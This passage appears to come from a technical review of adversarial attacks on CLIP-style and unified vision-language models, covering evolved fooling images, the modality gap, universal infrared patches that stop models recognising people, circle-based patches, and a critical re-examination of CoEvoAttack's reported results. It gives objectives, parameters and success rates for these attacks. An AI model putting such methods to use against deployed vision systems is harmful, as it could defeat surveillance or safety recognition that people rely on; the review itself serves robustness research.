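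Freiberger and colleagues compared CMA-ES with two white-box methods. The first, ordinary gradient descent, starts from random noise and can change pixels without limit. The second, PGD, starts from a photo and can change each pixel value by up to 15 out of 255. One test used the titles and artists of ten famous paintings as captions. Another used captions naming 25 random ImageNet classes and measured the share of real validation photos that had a lower similarity to their own class than the fooling image did.

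| Method | Similarity to the ten painting titles | Photos outscored, 25 target classes | Photos outscored, 975 other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from noise | 0.54–0.55 | 99.92% | 87.30% |
| PGD from a photo | 0.45–0.49 | 99.76% | 88.63% |
| CMA-ES on the latent code | 0.32–0.38 | 97.92% | 74.02% |

The paintings have similarities of 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles. The evolved image scored higher than every painting except Velázquez's *Las Meninas*, for which the published scores are both 0.33.

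The percentages for the target classes make the three methods look closer than they are. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photos per class, so each image was compared with 1,250 photos. The evolved image outscored all but 26 of them, the PGD image all but three, and the image from gradient descent all but one. Since real photos rarely score much above 0.3, an image that scores 0.33 beats nearly as many as one that scores 0.54. The similarities show a much larger advantage for the gradient methods.

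Freiberger and colleagues attribute the gap to CMA-ES having no gradients and being limited to images the decoder can generate. Their results don't separate these two causes, but gradient descent on the latent code, through the decoder, would. If it reached 0.5, the decoder would not be the limiting factor.

They also made only one image per method for each of these tests, so it is unclear how much the figures would change with a second run or another 25 classes. The evolutionary version attacked only two closely related CLIP models. The evidence that BLIP, SigLIP and a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder are also vulnerable comes from PGD attacks.

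### The modality gap

CLIP's training pulls a photo and its correct caption together, but their similarity is typically only about 0.3 because CLIP places images and captions in separate regions of the embedding space. This is known as the modality gap.

Training can leave the gap in place because it only requires a true pair to be more similar than the mismatched ones, and lowering every similarity by the same amount doesn't change which pair is closest. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, trace the gap to the untrained networks, which place images and captions in two tight, separate clusters. They prove that, under certain conditions, training first flattens each cluster along the line between the two, then aligns the pairs in all other directions. The distance between the clusters remains, so every image ends up with the same offset from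 its caption.

A simplified model shows how an attacker could exploit this. Suppose that a caption has the embedding (v, h) and its photo has (v, −h), both of length 1, where v is the content that they share and h is half the gap. Their similarity is then:

|v|² − h² = 1 − 2h²

For this to be 0.3, h must be about 0.59. An image with the embedding (0, 1) lies on the captions' side and has no content. Its similarity to every caption is h, or 0.59, about twice that of a correct photo. CLIP's real embeddings are less regular, but the example shows how one meaningless image can outscore many good matches.

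Natural photos don't have such embeddings, so Freiberger and colleagues propose that a fooling image must lie outside the region that photos occupy. Their PGD image fits this explanation. It still resembles the starting photo, but the two images' embeddings have a similarity of only 0.29. PGD also worked poorly when each value could change by 10 or less.

As a more direct test, they moved the two groups of embeddings closer together. The original evolved image had outscored 97.92% of photos, but after the shift it outscored only 1.28%. A new image evolved against the altered model outscored 38.64%. The new image is the better test because any change to the embeddings can spoil an image tuned to the old ones. The gap between the groups therefore seems to explain much of the vulnerability, and possibly more than the 38.64% suggests, since the shift closed only half the distance between their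 centres.

It is less certain whether the gap makes models less robust in general. Chowers and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a smaller gap makes a model less likely to change its answer when its embeddings are perturbed, without lowering its ordinary accuracy. Their experiments use disturbances such as random noise, rounding and reworded captions, which are milder than an image optimised to fool the model. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites two earlier attempts to narrow the gap after training, which sometimes made models perform worse. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap has no single effect or remedy across tasks.

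### The spread to other captions

Perhaps the most surprising result is in the table's last column, where the evolved image outscored 74.02% of photos, averaged over the 975 classes the search never used. Its mean similarity to those classes was about 0.27, only slightly below the 0.30 it reached for the 25 targets.

Freiberger and colleagues suggest that this happens because many ImageNet classes are related. To test the idea, they took the subtypes of words such as "dog" and "vegetable", used PGD to make an image for half of them, and measured its similarity to the other half. In most cases, the image was only slightly less similar to the second half than to the first. This shows that the effect spreads to related captions, but the experiment had no unrelated captions for comparison.

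The gap may be another cause. In the simplified model, an image near the centre of the captions would fit all of them, related or not. The painting test included one caption that the search did not target, "Random noise image". The paintings had similarities of 0.12 to 0.18 with it, and the three fooling images had 0.22 to 0.27. The fooling images were therefore closer than the paintings even to an unrelated caption, as the gap explanation predicts. But they were closer still to the titles they were made for, so part of the effect is specific to the targets. With only one such caption, it is hard to tell how large each part is.

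*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) reports an even wider spread in image search. An image optimised for 100 random queries was the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries, compared with 102 for the most common natural result.

### One patch for many infrared images

Hu and colleagues evolve a shape instead of a latent code. Their attack on infrared models, UCGP (universal curved-grid patch), searches for one patch that works on every image of a person, so the attacker doesn't have to repeat the search for each image.

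The patch is a grid of 5 × 5 cells. Each cell has a gate, and an open gate draws the cell's four sides, with neighbouring cells sharing the side between them. Each side also has a number that sets how far a control point moves from the side's middle, bending the side into a smooth curve. The control point can move by at most 0.4 times the side's length, and the middle of the curve moves half as far, so a 20-pixel side can bulge by up to 4 pixels. With 25 gates and 60 sides, a candidate has 85 numbers, whereas even a small patch has thousands of pixel values.

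The fitness comes from embeddings and doesn't involve captions or class probabilities. Before the search, Hu and colleagues collect the embeddings of unaltered images of people, compute their mean μ, and find the main directions in which they vary. These directions form the columns of a matrix B. If z′ is the embedding of an image with the patch, its displacement is:

r = ‖(I − B·Bᵀ)(z′ − μ)‖²

This measures only movement outside the usual directions, because movement along them might just reflect a different pose or distance. For example, if people vary only along the first of three axes and z′ − μ is (0.3, 0.4, 0), the displacement is 0.4² = 0.16.

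A second term in the objective measures whether the patch changes which images have similar embeddings. For each image i, it turns the distances to the other images into weights that add up to 1. The change is Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ·ln(Pᵢⱼ/Qᵢⱼ), where Pᵢⱼ are the weights before the patch and Qᵢⱼ are the weights after it. This is zero if the weights stay the same. If an image has two neighbours with weights 0.8 and 0.2 and the patch makes both 0.5, the change is 0.19. The objective also includes a small penalty for patches that are large, sharp-edged or very different from their surroundings.

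Removing either of the objective's two main terms lowered the success rate on OpenAI's CLIP, from 94.33% with the full objective to 68.33% without the neighbour term and 35.00% without the displacement term.

A patch that works only when perfectly aligned would be of little use in the physical world. Hu and colleagues therefore score each candidate under several random simulated conditions, which include sensor noise, bending of the patch, and changes in angle, scale and brightness, and average the results. Suppose patch A displaces the embedding by 0.40 when perfectly aligned but by only 0.05 in three other conditions, while patch B displaces it by 0.20 in all four. The averages are 0.14 and 0.20, so the search ranks B higher. A candidate can still survive by luck, as with GenAttack against random input processing.

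The search uses Meta Differential Evolution (MetaDE), in which one DE search tunes the settings of another, such as scale and crossover rate. Hu and colleagues run it with a population of 50 for 100 generations. Their pseudocode includes ordinary mutation, crossover and parent–child comparison, plus a step that replaces part of the population when progress stalls, but it does not specify the tuning step.

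UCGP's objective requires the full embedding of every submitted image, so, as Hu and colleagues stress, it is not an output-only attack. Its success rates therefore can't show what an attacker with text-only access could achieve. The search for CLIPMasterPrints requires less access, since it needs only one similarity per caption.

### What the infrared patch achieved

In the main test, Hu and colleagues used 300 images of people and counted any prediction other than "person" as a success. They adapted three earlier infrared patterns, designed mainly to fool object detectors, as baselines. They also tested UCGP with one component changed at a time:

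| Encoder | UCGP | Best earlier pattern | Pixel values instead of a grid | Straight sides only | Ordinary DE instead of MetaDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 94.33% | 22.67% | 30.33% | 7.00% | 76.00% |
| OpenCLIP | 61.67% | 34.00% | 21.67% | 5.00% | 54.67% |
| EVA-CLIP | 48.00% | 27.67% | 12.33% | 4.33% | 46.33% |
| Meta-CLIP | 34.33% | 20.67% | 13.33% | 3.67% | 30.33% |

The advantage over the earlier patterns is large on OpenAI CLIP and smaller on the other models. MetaDE improved results by 18 points on OpenAI CLIP but by only 2 to 7 points on the others, so the choice of encoding had a much larger effect than the search algorithm.

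These images came from Infrared-COCO, a collection of synthetic infrared images made from ordinary photos, and Hu and colleagues had fine-tuned every model on it. They also seem to have optimised and tested each patch on the same 300 images. On four other infrared datasets, the patch for OpenAI CLIP still succeeded on 93% to 100% of images, but success on OpenCLIP fell from 61.67% to between 15% and 26%. The 61.67% figure therefore greatly overstates how well the OpenCLIP patch works on new images.

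Transfer between models was weaker. A patch made for OpenAI CLIP on Infrared-COCO fooled Meta-CLIP on 51.15% of images, but OpenCLIP and EVA-CLIP on only about 14%. The published averages for OpenAI CLIP patches, 31% to 51% depending on the dataset, include success on OpenAI CLIP itself. Excluding that model, the averages range from about 8% to 35%.

A language model scored captions and answers to questions from 0 to 100 for six systems built on the OpenAI and EVA encoders. The patch lowered caption scores, which started between 63 and 73, by 15.24 to 19.52 points, and question-answering scores by 15.54 to 22.55 points. The earlier patterns lowered both by less in every case. The patch therefore harmed performance on tasks that the search hadn't used, but the systems kept most of their original scores. Caption scores fell about as much with the EVA encoder as with OpenAI's, although the patch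 caused only half as many classification errors on EVA-CLIP, so classification success is a poor guide to how badly a patch will affect captions.

Hu and colleagues also evolved separate patches for other objects on OpenAI CLIP. These patches succeeded on 98.67% of dogs, 61.00% of cars and 56.00% of bicycles. In recordings of real scenes, the patch for people succeeded on an average of 70.76% of frames indoors and 73.96% outdoors. The frames came from a continuous video of each scene, 80 to 90 seconds long at three frames per second, so many were nearly identical and there were far fewer independent tests than frames. The error rate on the same scenes with a plain patch of equal size would help show how much the evolved shape contributed.

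### Circles, triangles and rectangles

Shape encodings have also worked on ordinary image classifiers. *Art-Attack* (Williams and Li, 2022) builds a perturbation from overlapping, semi-transparent shapes and clips the result to an L∞ limit of 5% of the full range. A circle takes seven numbers: two for its centre, one for its radius, three for its colour and one for its transparency. A rectangle takes eight and a triangle ten. The attack uses random local search and doesn't combine candidates.

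In targeted attacks on three CIFAR-10 classifiers, attacks with five circles succeeded 54% to 59% of the time, and attacks with 100 circles succeeded 94% to 99% of the time. With five shapes, rectangles and triangles did better than circles, at 73% to 83%. But their success rates peaked at 89% to 96% with about 35 shapes, then fell as more shapes made the search harder. Williams and Li limited the size of the circles but not of the other shapes, which may explain why extra circles kept helping, since small shapes can add detail without covering what is already there.

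Even the worst setting of the shape attacks beat GenAttack and the gradient-estimating attack by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. Those two attacks searched an 8 × 8 colour grid of 192 numbers, while the shape attacks searched from 35 numbers (five circles) to 700 (100 circles). The number of parameters can't explain the result, since the shape attacks did better with both fewer and more than 192. The grid may have made the other two attacks less effective, because Alzantot and colleagues had reported a 96.5% success rate for GenAttack on CIFAR-10 when it evolved every pixel value, though against a different network.

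In *CamoPatch* (2023), Williams and Li evolve a 40 × 40 patch made of 100 circles, so the search covers 700 numbers and a position instead of 4,800 pixel values. Once a patch fools the model, the search tries to make it look more like the part of the image it covers. With 10,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 92% of images against a vision transformer and 90% against ResNet-50, compared with 81% and 84% for Patch-RS, the random-search patch attack from *Sparse-RS*. On VGG-16, an older network, the difference between the methods wasn't significant.

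The two attacks differ most in how visible their patches are. On ResNet-50, the reported L2 distance from the covered area was 0.08 for the circles and 0.67 for Patch-RS. When Williams and Li changed Patch-RS to minimise this distance as well, it only fell to 0.45. Although Patch-RS works directly on pixels, its encoding is more restrictive than the circles, because it sets every colour channel to its minimum or maximum and so can't imitate most surfaces closely enough to reduce the distance further.

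Later work applied these ideas to other targets. *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods* (Williams, Schrouff and Goetz, 2025) evolves circles to mislead tools that explain a network's decisions. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) applies an evolution strategy to the latent code of an image generator to fool object detectors. Using a latent code is meant to keep the patch close to natural images, whereas CLIPMasterPrints have to move away from them. None of these shape and patch attacks was tested on multimodal models.

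### What fewer numbers gain and exclude

The variants of UCGP allow a nearly controlled comparison between searching over pixel values and searching over 85 numbers. The pixel search succeeded on only 30.33% of images against OpenAI CLIP, even though it can produce almost any curved grid. With the same number of queries, the search over 85 numbers found better patches.

Simplifying the encoding further lowered success instead, to 7.00%. A grid with straight sides is a curved grid with every bend set to zero, so it needs only the 25 gates. The drop suggests that almost no straight grid works and that the simpler encoding excluded the solutions. But its size is puzzling, because the curves bend the lines only slightly, and the three earlier patterns, which had no such curves, fooled the same model on 19% to 23% of images. Repeated runs would show whether the search over straight grids had simply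 gone badly.

The attack by Duwe and colleagues provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. On ImageNet, where it evolved a coarse grid, it produced the smallest perturbations on average, but on CIFAR-100, where it evolved all 3,072 pixel values, two other attacks produced smaller ones on average. The images and networks also differed between the two tests, so the encoding may not explain the difference in results.

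Even with a good encoding, the search can miss much better patches. UCGP's patch for Meta-CLIP fooled it on only 34.33% of the Infrared-COCO images, the lowest rate among the four infrared encoders. But the patch made for OpenAI CLIP fooled Meta-CLIP on 51.15% of them, and a patch made for Meta-CLIP on another dataset fooled it on 70.21%. All three patches use the same 85-number encoding, so if the test images were comparable, the search missed a patch at least twice as effective as the one it returned. It may have stopped too early, or the fitness function may have rewarded displaced embeddings instead of wrong answers. In either case, the 34.33% is a poor measure of Meta-CLIP's robustness.

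## Combining gradients with a population inside an object's box

Most of the attacks described so far use evolution because the attacker has no gradients. CoEvoAttack, which Lin and colleagues published in August 2026, uses both evolution and gradients. It improves every member of a population with gradient steps, then selects and breeds the results. A defence called ER-APT uses a similar combination to make training images.

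CoEvoAttack is a white-box attack on Florence-2. It changes the image only inside one object's bounding box and tries to make the model mistake that object for another, such as a cat for a dog, in every task it performs. Lin and colleagues also test whether the attack transfers to two other unified models, OFA and UnifiedIO-2.

### The benchmark and the earlier attack

The test images and the main rival both come from Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *One Object, Multiple Lies*. Their benchmark, CrossVLAD, contains 3,000 photos from the COCO collection. Each photo has a source object that fills 10% to 50% of the picture, and a target class that doesn't appear in it. There are 79 pairs of source and target, such as cat and dog or bicycle and motorcycle. The model performs four tasks on each altered image, and the attack succeeds at each under these conditions:

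- **Captioning:** the caption names the target and doesn't name the source.
- **Detection:** the model draws a box labelled as the target that overlaps the object's true box by more than 0.6.
- **Region naming:** given the true box, the model names the target.
- **Locating:** asked to find the target, the model returns a box that overlaps the true one by more than 0.6.

Overlap is again shared area divided by total area. The main score is the four-task rate, the share of images on which all four attacks succeed. This standard is strict, but the targets are fairly easy because each of the 79 pairs stays within one category. Zhao and colleagues found that changes within a category, such as one animal to another, generally succeed more often than changes between categories.

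Their own attack, CRAFT, first finds the image tokens that cover the object. It then uses gradients to make the features of those tokens resemble the target's text embedding and differ from those of other classes:

L = max(0, cos(F, E⁻) − cos(F, E⁺) + τ)

F stands for the features of the object's tokens, E⁺ for the target's embedding and E⁻ for the embeddings to avoid. The margin τ is 0.9. If the target is "dog", the word to avoid is "cat", and the features have a similarity of 0.3 to "dog" and 0.6 to "cat", the loss is 1.2. It reaches zero only when the similarity to "dog" exceeds the similarity to "cat" by 0.9. PGD lowers the loss in 100 steps of 4/255, under an L∞ limit of 16/255. The printed update has a plus sign, which would raise the loss, so it is presumably a misprint. CRAFT has no mask, so any pixel in the image can change, although the loss depends only on the object's tokens.

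On Florence-2, Zhao and colleagues varied both the features in the loss and the classes to avoid. The four-task rates were:

| Features in the loss | No class to avoid | Source class only | All classes except the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 17.0% | 25.7% | 15.0% |
| Object's tokens | 46.0% | 32.8% | 47.1% |

Using the object's own tokens made by far the largest difference. With those tokens, avoiding all the other classes added only one point, and avoiding only the source class made the attack much worse, although doing so had helped with whole-image features.

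### How CoEvoAttack works

CoEvoAttack starts from the same idea and adds a mask M, which is 1 inside the object's box and 0 outside it. The attack then evolves two populations, one of text embeddings and one of perturbations.

The text population contains nine embeddings, all within a distance of 0.05 of eₛ, the embedding of the source class. Their fitness is:

F(e) = −( |cos(e, z₀) − cos(eₛ, z₀)| + ‖e − eₛ‖ + β·cos(e, eₜ) )

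Here z₀ is the average feature of the object's tokens in the unaltered photo, and eₜ is the embedding of the target class. A text candidate scores well if it fits the original object about as closely as the source class does, stays near that class and doesn't resemble the target. In each of 20 rounds, the attack keeps the best three, then refills the population with mutated copies and weighted averages of pairs. This is meant to produce near-synonyms for "cat" that the altered object should stop resembling.

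For a perturbation δ, let z be the average feature of the object's tokens in the altered photo. The image loss is:

L(δ) = 1 − cos(z, eₜ) + h · (average of cos(z, eₖ) over the nine text candidates)

The weight h is 0.2. Suppose the object starts with a similarity of 0.3 to "dog" and an average of 0.6 to the nine versions of "cat". The loss is 1 − 0.3 + 0.12 = 0.82. If the attack changes these similarities to 0.7 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.34.

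The image population also has nine members. Each starts as random noise inside the box, between −32/255 and 32/255, and then goes through 100 iterations. In each one, the attack computes the gradient of every candidate's loss, divides it by its average absolute size to get g, and updates a running total called the momentum:

m ← μ·m + g

δ ← clip( δ − αₜ · sign(m) ⊙ M )

Momentum prevents a single opposing gradient from reversing the search. With μ = 0.9, if a pixel's gradients are −1, −1 and +1.5, its momentum is −1, −1.9 and −0.21, so the pixel keeps moving in the same direction at the third step. The step size αₜ falls smoothly from 8/255 to 0.8/255, which makes later changes smaller.

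After these gradient steps, the attack keeps the three candidates with the lowest loss and makes new ones from them. Mutation adds noise of up to 3.2/255 to each value. Crossover takes a weighted average of two perturbations, with one random weight for the whole image. The attack then reapplies the mask and the L∞ limit to every new candidate. At the end, it returns the candidate with the lowest loss from any generation.

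The two populations in CoEvoAttack don't adapt to each other, despite the attack's name. The text fitness depends only on the unaltered photo and the class names, and the text population is final before it enters the image loss. The attack never differentiates through the part of the model that writes the answers, so a grey-box attacker who had the text embeddings could run it too.

### Does it beat CRAFT?

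Lin and colleagues report that CoEvoAttack fooled all four tasks on 44.3% of images on Florence-2, compared with 35.5% for CRAFT. But Zhao and colleagues had reported 47.1% for CRAFT on the same benchmark and model, with half the L∞ limit. The four-task rates for all three models are:

| Model | CRAFT, as first published | CRAFT, as reported by Lin and colleagues | CoEvoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
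| Florence-2 | 47.1% | 35.5% | 44.3% |
| OFA | 28.6% | 20.4% | 22.4% |
| UnifiedIO-2 | 48.5% | 40.5% | 51.0% |

CoEvoAttack trails CRAFT's original figures on two of the three models. Lin and colleagues don't explain why their own CRAFT results are lower than the original ones. They report a captioning rate of 53.0% for CRAFT on Florence-2, compared with 76.5% originally, so the two versions must differ in some important setting. CoEvoAttack didn't need the advantage of the larger limit, since it reached 44.1% at 16/255.

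The figures for the other four rivals are identical to those that Zhao and colleagues published, which come from attacks at 16/255 with white-box access to each model. This makes the results on OFA and UnifiedIO-2 hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues state that they made their images on Florence-2. If so, CoEvoAttack beat its rivals on OFA and UnifiedIO-2 with less access than they had, and it fooled UnifiedIO-2, which the search never used, more often than Florence-2. UnifiedIO-2 may be an easier target, but transfer usually weakens an attack, so it would be worth checking whether the same images were used on all three models.

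A simpler gradient attack also comes close to CoEvoAttack. Zhao and colleagues ran four versions of PGD, each minimising the model's training loss for a single task. The version for region naming fooled all four tasks 42.0% of the time, while the other three did so 15.3%, 21.3% and 31.6% of the time. The supplement to CoEvoAttack lists its rate as 62.3% in this comparison, but according to the main results, that is the rate for fooling at least three tasks. The correct figure reduces CoEvoAttack's lead over the region-naming attack from 20 points to 2.

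Some of the published averages are wrong too. The single-task rates for Attack-Bard, a competing attack that maximises the probability of a target caption, average 45.5% on Florence-2, but both papers give 30.8%. In the tables by Lin and colleagues, the averages for CRAFT on OFA, for PGD with the box and for CoEvoAttack without the box also don't match the rates in their rows. The four-task rate is safer to use, although readers can't check it in the same way.

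CoEvoAttack's success rate on all four tasks at once is 44.3%. If success on one task were independent of success on the others, its single-task rates would give a four-task rate of only about 23%, so the tasks tend to fail on the same images. This fits the idea that one distortion of the object's representation disrupts all four tasks, although some images may be easier to attack on every task.

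Making several tasks fail with one image seems to depend on the tasks sharing a network. When Hu and colleagues tested the X-shaped attack on separate models for classification, captioning and question answering, no image produced the target on all three tasks. None did when the attack could choose its pixels freely, either.

### What the box does

Lin and colleagues removed parts of CoEvoAttack in turn, all on Florence-2:

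| Version | Captioning | Detection | Region naming | Locating | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, whole image | 62.5% | 34.3% | 77.6% | 43.1% | 24.6% |
| PGD, box | 60.1% | 49.3% | 72.0% | 49.3% | 31.1% |
| Image evolution, box | 62.0% | 57.3% | 77.1% | 64.8% | 41.4% |
| Text evolution, box | 60.9% | 56.8% | 71.8% | 70.9% | 44.0% |
| Both, whole image | 79.0% | 53.1% | 80.6% | 52.6% | 38.5% |
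| Both, box | 70.7% | 61.1% | 84.6% | 62.8% | 44.3% |

Adding the box raised the four-task rate by about 6 points for both PGD and the full attack. With 3,000 images, the standard error of a single rate is at most 0.9 points, so these increases are unlikely to be due to chance.

In the full attack, the box constraint lowered captioning success from 79.0% to 70.7% but improved detection and locating by 8 and 10 points. This makes sense because a caption describes the whole scene, so a perturbation that spreads dog-like features across the picture may make the word "dog" more likely. But it can also make the model draw the dog's box too large. The overlap between a box covering the entire picture and the true box equals the share of the picture that the object fills, which is at most 0.5 in this benchmark and too low to count.

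The same explanation may account for the opposite effects of raising the L∞ limit from 8/255 to 64/255. Captioning success rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, but locating success fell from 70.5% to 58.5%. Locating was also much easier to attack at a limit of 4/255, where attacks succeeded on 63.6% of images, compared with less than 3% for every other task. It apparently takes only a slight change to the image for the model to accept the cat when asked to find a dog, and a much larger one for it to call the cat a dog unprompted.

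It is less clear whether the benefit comes from confining the changes to the box or from computing the loss on the object's tokens. Lin and colleagues describe the box as a limit on the pixels. Yet their two PGD results, 24.6% and 31.1%, are close to the 25.7% and 32.8% that Zhao and colleagues got without any mask, by switching from whole-image features to the object's tokens. If the version without the box also used whole-image features, the experiment changed both the mask and the loss. Removing only the mask, while keeping the loss on the object's tokens, would separate the two effects.

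An attacker doesn't need perfect boxes. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the true boxes with ones from the object detector YOLOv10, CRAFT's four-task rate fell only from 47% to 45%. CoEvoAttack relies more on the box because it can't change anything outside it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that small, hidden or badly located objects may cause problems. CrossVLAD excludes the smallest objects.

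*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) also reports that attacks on classifiers succeeded less often when a mask protected the background, and suggests that models use the background for recognition. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Learnable Patch-wise Masks* (2023), by contrast, found that masks evolved for transfer mostly kept the foreground. It attributes this to different models recognising an object from similar features but relying on different parts of the background. Restricting an attack to a foreground box could therefore weaken it against the model it was made for but still help it transfer to others.

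*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence. Its attack, SAGA, uses gradients from three CLIP models to make images that cause other models to output a chosen caption. It works on one region at a time, starting with the one that gets the most attention from an open model captioning the photo, then moving to the next most important regions.

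On Gemini 2.5 Flash, this attack succeeded on 51.8% of 1,000 images. Attacking random regions succeeded on 47.2% and attacking the least important ones on 46.2%, so choosing regions by importance helped only a little. Staying in the first region lowered success more, to an average of 35% across four models, compared with 49% for the full sequence. Kwak and colleagues explain that regions the attack doesn't touch can still support the original meaning. That would also explain why CoEvoAttack loses captioning success when confined to the box.

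### Does a population find what one gradient path misses?

Lin and colleagues argue that a single gradient path may get stuck, while a population explores several promising regions at once. Their theorem supports the second half of this argument. If a random starting point has probability p of landing among sufficiently strong perturbations, then the probability that at least one of K independent starts does so is:

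1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 0.05 and K = 9, this is 0.37, compared with 0.05 for one start. The formula is correct, but it applies equally to nine independent runs of PGD. It has no term for selection, mutation or crossover, so it isn't evidence that evolution is useful.

It also describes the starting points before any gradient step. Random noise almost never makes Florence-2 call a cat a dog, so for any margin that matters, p is probably close to zero, and so is 9p. The relevant quantity is the chance that a start leads to success after 100 steps. If every image gave each start a 31.1% chance, the average for PGD in the box, nine restarts would succeed on 96.5% of images. If PGD instead always succeeded on 31.1% of images and never on the rest, nine restarts would still succeed on only 31.1%.

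Image evolution reached 41.4%, which is much closer to the second case. The comparison is rough, because CoEvoAttack picks the candidate with the lowest loss and doesn't check which one fools all four tasks. But it suggests that success depends much more on the image than on a lucky start.

The tests of population size support the same conclusion. With p = 0.05, the formula gives 0.26 for six candidates and 0.54 for fifteen. In the experiment, image populations of 6, 9, 12 and 15 had four-task rates of 43.2%, 44.3%, 43.5% and 43.7%. Lin and colleagues conclude that nine is the best size and that larger populations contain redundant candidates. But the differences are about as large as the standard error, so it is safer to conclude that size made no measurable difference in this range. If more candidates don't help, it is hard to argue that the attack works by exploring more regions.

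Mądry and colleagues found with 100,000 restarts that separate maxima often have similar losses. Restarts can still reveal weaknesses that longer runs miss, though it can take a great many of them. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports an accuracy of 57.4% for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attack. Running PGD for 100 steps without restarts lowered this only to 57.2%, while an outside evaluation with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images.

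*Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) found that starting points chosen to make the model's outputs differ worked better than ordinary random ones at every setting tested. CoEvoAttack starts from ordinary random noise.

If a single path does get stuck, shrinking its steps may help without the need for a population. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, studied attacks that move every pixel by the sign of its gradient. When they attacked one classifier with images made on another, the success rate of a basic attack fell from 37.1% after 2 steps to 15.5% after 20. They attribute this to step sizes that don't shrink as the search approaches a maximum, so the attack keeps overshooting. Making each pixel's steps smaller over time improved both success and stability.

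### What selection and crossover add

Replacing PGD with image evolution inside the box raised the four-task rate from 31.1% to 41.4%, but the gain may not come from evolution alone. Image evolution also uses momentum, shrinking steps and the best result from any generation, while Lin and colleagues describe their baseline as plain PGD. It computes nine gradients per iteration to PGD's one, although they report that the evolutionary search takes less time. Tao and colleagues' method differs from CoEvoAttack's step schedule, but their results show that step sizes alone can have a large effect. The fair comparison would be the best of nine independent PGD runs with the same momentum and step schedule.

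Adding image evolution to text evolution raises the main score, the four-task rate, only from 44.0% to 44.3%, which is well within chance. The rate for at least three tasks rises more, from 58.8% to 62.3%, and captioning and region naming improve by about 10 and 13 points. But locating falls by 8 points, which cancels the benefit for the four-task rate, the strictest measure.

Other population methods did worse when Lin and colleagues substituted them for the genetic algorithm on the image side and kept the rest of the attack the same. Differential evolution and a particle swarm had four-task rates of 39.1% and 41.1% respectively, below the 44.0% of the version with no image population, so adding a population does not by itself improve the attack. The differential evolution variant scored 79.4% on captioning and 53.1% on locating, similar to the attack without the box. It may have favoured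 the same kind of spread-out change within the box, or the mask may not have worked properly.

Selection may do some harm. CoEvoAttack selects after every gradient step, so it discards six of the nine starting points after the first step, apart from whatever crossover preserves. The loss is still a poor predictor of where a path will end at that stage. Within a few more generations, all nine candidates may descend from one start. Independent restarts would follow all nine paths to the end, which is closer to what the theorem assumes.

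Crossover by averaging also shrinks the change wherever the parents disagree. After many sign steps, most values in a perturbation are probably near the limit of ±32/255, and two unrelated perturbations have opposite signs at about half of these values. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, +32/255 and −32/255 average to +16/255. Early in the search, two steps of 8/255 restore the original size. By the end, a step is only 0.8/255, so this takes 20 steps. Late crossover can therefore succeed only when the parents are already similar, and then there is little to combine.

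In *Crossover, Macromutation, and Population-Based Search* (1995), Terry Jones points out that if crossover doesn't pass useful information between candidates, a genetic algorithm should do no better on average than simpler methods without a population. His test, called "headless chicken" crossover, replaces one of the two parents with a random candidate. If the search does just as well, crossover was only acting as a large mutation. *Subtree Crossover*, a 1997 follow-up, found that two versions of this random-parent method matched or beat ordinary crossover at evolving computer programs. The equivalent test for CoEvoAttack would be to average a good perturbation with fresh noise inside the box. Lin and colleagues didn't try this, and they didn't test selection or mutation separately.

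Populations can beat restarts when there are no gradients. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) compared an evolutionary search over latent codes with a local search that restarted after 1,000 evaluations without improvement, giving both the same total number of evaluations. Evolution found significantly more attacks for some handwritten digits, such as 3 and 5, and the local search had particular difficulty with CIFAR-10 photos. Without gradients, candidates are the only source of information about which direction to take. In CoEvoAttack, each candidate already has a gradient with an entry for every pixel in the box, so the rest of the population can add much less.

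### Does the text need to evolve?

The text embeddings that CoEvoAttack evolves can hardly differ from the source embedding, although text evolution seems to be the more valuable half of the method, having raised the four-task rate in the box from 31.1% to 44.0%. The fitness function penalises distance from the source embedding and any change in how well the candidate fits the object, and both penalties are zero at the source. Moving away can raise fitness only by reducing similarity to the target. If embeddings have length 1 and β is below 1, that gain is always smaller than the distance penalty, so the best possible text candidate is the unchanged embedding of "cat".

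The search operators lead to the same result. If an embedding has 1,000 numbers and each receives random noise of up to 0.05, the total displacement is about 0.9, so the attack has to pull every starting candidate back to the edge of its allowed region, at a distance of 0.05. Mutation adds noise of up to 0.005 to each number, a displacement of about 0.09, so mutated candidates also land outside the region and have to be pulled back to its edge. Only averaging two candidates normally brings them closer to the centre. Since closer candidates usually score higher, 20 rounds of evolution probably bring nine random neighbours of "cat" closer to being copies of it.

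The effect on the image loss is tiny in any case. Moving a text embedding of length 1 by 0.05 changes its similarity to the image by about 0.05 at most. With a weight of 0.2, that changes the loss by no more than 0.01, compared with a drop of 0.48 in the earlier example of a cat becoming a dog. Consistent with this, text population sizes from 6 to 15 gave four-task rates between 42.9% and 44.3%.

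So the gain of 13 points is unlikely to come from evolving the text. It might come from pushing the image away from the source class, if the PGD baseline didn't do that. But in CRAFT, Zhao and colleagues found that avoiding only the source class lowered the rate from 46.0% to 32.8%. CRAFT gives the class to avoid the same weight as the target, while CoEvoAttack gives it a fifth of that. If the PGD baseline used the source class at full weight, as its rate of 31.1% may indicate, text evolution may have helped mainly by reducing the weight of a term that was lowering the rate.

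Running the attack without evolving anything, at weights of 0, 0.2 and 1, could separate these explanations. The box, the plain source embedding and the gradient steps would stay the same. If the run at 0.2 also reached about 44%, the text population would be unnecessary.

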